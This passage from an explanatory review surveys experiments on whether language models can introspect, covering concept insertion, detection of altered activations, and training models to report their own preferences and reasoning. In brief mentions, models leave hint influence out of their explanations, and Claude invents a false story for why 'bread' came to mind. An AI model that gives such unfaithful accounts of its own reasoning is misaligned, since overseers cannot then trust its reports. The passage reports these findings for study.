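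There is some evidence that a model's reports can carry information about the content of its internal states. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, inserted one of nine concepts into a Qwen model's earlier context. The model's later response carried 0.61 bits of information about which concept had been inserted, and 1.05 bits when the prompt included a document arguing that AI introspection is possible. Perfect identification of nine equally likely concepts would give log₂ 9, or about 3.2 bits. Lederman and Mahowald reply that this design does not clearly separate recognising a concept from merely being pushed towards naming it.

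### An odd state or an odd prompt

A model that reports a change to its internal states may have detected only that something is unusual. In Lindsey's experiment, the trials with altered internal states were also the only unusual ones, so a "yes" could mean either. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) added trials that told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept but did not alter its internal states directly. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, which had detected real insertions, often reported an insertion in these trials too. Even when the prompt offered manipulation by text as a possible answer, they could not reliably tell the two kinds of manipulation apart.

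Singh and colleagues argue that the models may be responding to irregularity in general. A simple program could print "my activations were altered" whenever the numbers in a layer grew too large. Its reports would be accurate and the altered state would cause them, but the program would not represent anything about its own thinking. Singh and colleagues acknowledge, however, that a model that can't identify the source of a state might still be aware of the state. A person can notice a tune stuck in their head without knowing where they heard it.

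*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) examined how models detect an inserted concept. In Gemma 3, some features in the layers just after the insertion respond to unusual activity and suppress later features that would otherwise make the model say it detects nothing. Naming the concept relies on largely separate mechanisms in later layers. This is good evidence that the inserted state causes the report through a path inside the network, though that path seems to work more by signaling that activity is unusual than by examining its content.

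The same work found that chat training affects how much models report. Before chat training, Gemma reported an insertion about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. Afterwards it made no false reports, but it reported only 10.8% of real insertions at the strength tested. When the researchers removed a pattern of activity associated with refusing requests, detection rose to 63.8% and false reports rose to 7.3%. Training a model to deny having thoughts may therefore suppress accurate reports as well as false ones, so a chatbot's denial that it notices anything is also weak evidence.

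### Information that does not reach the report

Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, tested eight open models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters and found no ability to report their own internal states. Ferrara altered parts of the models' internal activity while they worked on ordinary benchmark questions, then asked whether their computation had changed. The score was the probability that a model gave a stronger sign of change in an altered run than in an unaltered one, counting ties as half. The models scored 0.5007, while guessing or always answering yes would score 0.5.

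The information was nevertheless present in the networks. In the two models Ferrara checked, a simple classifier could tell from the internal states whether a run had been altered, with 95.8% and 75.0% accuracy. A further experiment showed that a model could also use this information, which the classifier results alone do not establish. After training to report such changes, the model correctly identified all 100 altered and all 100 unaltered runs, including types of alteration it had not seen in training. One untrained Qwen model gave the same yes-or-no answer every time, but expressed less confidence when its states had been altered. Judged by its confidence, it scored 0.647.

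Ferrara's models were much smaller than Lederman and Mahowald's and were altered differently, so the results don't necessarily conflict. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) found that accuracy can depend heavily on where the alteration is made. They gave the larger Olmo 3 model nine numbered sentences, altered its internal activity during one of them and asked which. Guessing would be right 11.1% of the time. The base model was right 89.6% of the time when they made the change at the first layer, but 37.7% when they made it six layers later.

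The alteration leaves an obvious trace, which makes the high score less impressive. Early in training, a simple classifier could already identify the altered sentence with 98.3% accuracy, while the model's own answers were at chance. Even in untrained networks with random parameters, a classifier could find it 31.5% of the time. A model may therefore be able to report the location of such a change without any general ability to inspect its own processing.

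### Training models to describe themselves

If the information is there but rarely reaches the report, developers could train models to report it. In earlier work by Jan Betley and others, models trained to make risky choices went on to describe themselves as risk-seeking, though nobody had given them that description. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, tested whether such self-descriptions could be more precise. They trained GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini to choose on behalf of 100 characters, each with randomly generated preferences. Macbeth, for instance, had to choose between flats that differed in five ways, such as ceiling height and size. Each choice went to the option with the higher score:

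score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w₅a₅

Here the a's are the flat's features and the w's are how much Macbeth cares about each. The models saw 50 choices per character but never the weights. In separate conversations, Plunkett and colleagues asked the models how heavily they weighed each feature, then measured the correlation between these answers and the weights that best explained the models' new choices. The researchers then trained the models on accurate reports for some characters and tested them on others. They also tested preferences that the models had before the experiment.

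| Preferences reported | GPT-4o before training on reports | GPT-4o after | GPT-4o-mini before | GPT-4o-mini after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned in the experiment | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Already present | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.40 | 0.70 |

Common sense can't explain the results for the learned preferences, because Macbeth, for example, was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones. Reports from the original GPT-4o, which had not learned these preferences, had a correlation of only 0.10. People's reports of their own weights have reached a correlation of about 0.8 at best.

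Plunkett and colleagues leave open whether the models introspect. Learning to choose high ceilings may also have taught the models to write that ceilings matter, without the report drawing on the process that makes the choice. The choices and reports would then agree because the same training produced both. Researchers could test this by changing the preference inside the network and checking whether the report changes too. The experiment in which GPT-4o predicted its changed answers is close to this test, but it also used further training, which could have changed both the answers and the predictions.

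A model's reports can depend on its internal states even if it was trained to give them. Children also learn from other people how to describe their feelings, and their descriptions can still depend on what they feel. Singh and colleagues nevertheless exclude such models from their tests, because training may build a mechanism for one task instead of revealing a general ability. Reports from a trained model are therefore most convincing when they are accurate about kinds of states that the training did not cover.

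### From noticing a state to giving a reason

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained models on a task closer to giving reasons. They added hints to multiple-choice questions and trained a copy of Qwen3-8B to predict whether removing the hint would change the original model's answer, and if so, to what. The copy was exactly right 83.4% of the time, compared with 58.1% for a Llama model with the same training and 8.9% for Qwen without the training. A model can therefore learn to report the influence of a hint, which models in the hint tests often left out of their explanations.

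It is less clear that this depends on a model's access to itself. In another of their experiments, models learned to describe what individual features in Llama-3.1-8B responded to. The slightly older Llama-3-8B did this as well as Llama-3.1-8B, while a Llama model with 70 billion parameters did worse. Similarity to the network being described may matter more than being that network. Binder and colleagues had also found that Llama had no advantage in predicting whether it would change its answer when a user challenged it. Llama predicted its own behavior correctly 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's behavior correctly 76.5% of the time.

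Noticing an inserted concept is far from giving a reason for an answer. A reason has to identify both a state and its effect on the answer, but a model that notices an insertion may not know what the concept is. Insertions also never occur in ordinary use. In Ackerman's game, the relevant state was just not knowing what was in a box, and models without a reasoning trace did not reliably act on their ignorance.

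In another experiment, Lindsey forced Claude to reply "bread" to an unrelated sentence and then asked whether it had meant to say that. Claude normally answered that it was an accident. When Lindsey inserted the concept of bread into Claude's internal activity while it was reading the sentence, before the forced reply, Claude more often said it had meant the word. Inserting an unrelated concept, or inserting "bread" after the reply, did not have this effect. Claude's judgement about whether it had meant the word therefore depended on its earlier internal state. But Claude then made up a story about why bread had come to mind, when in fact Lindsey had put it there.
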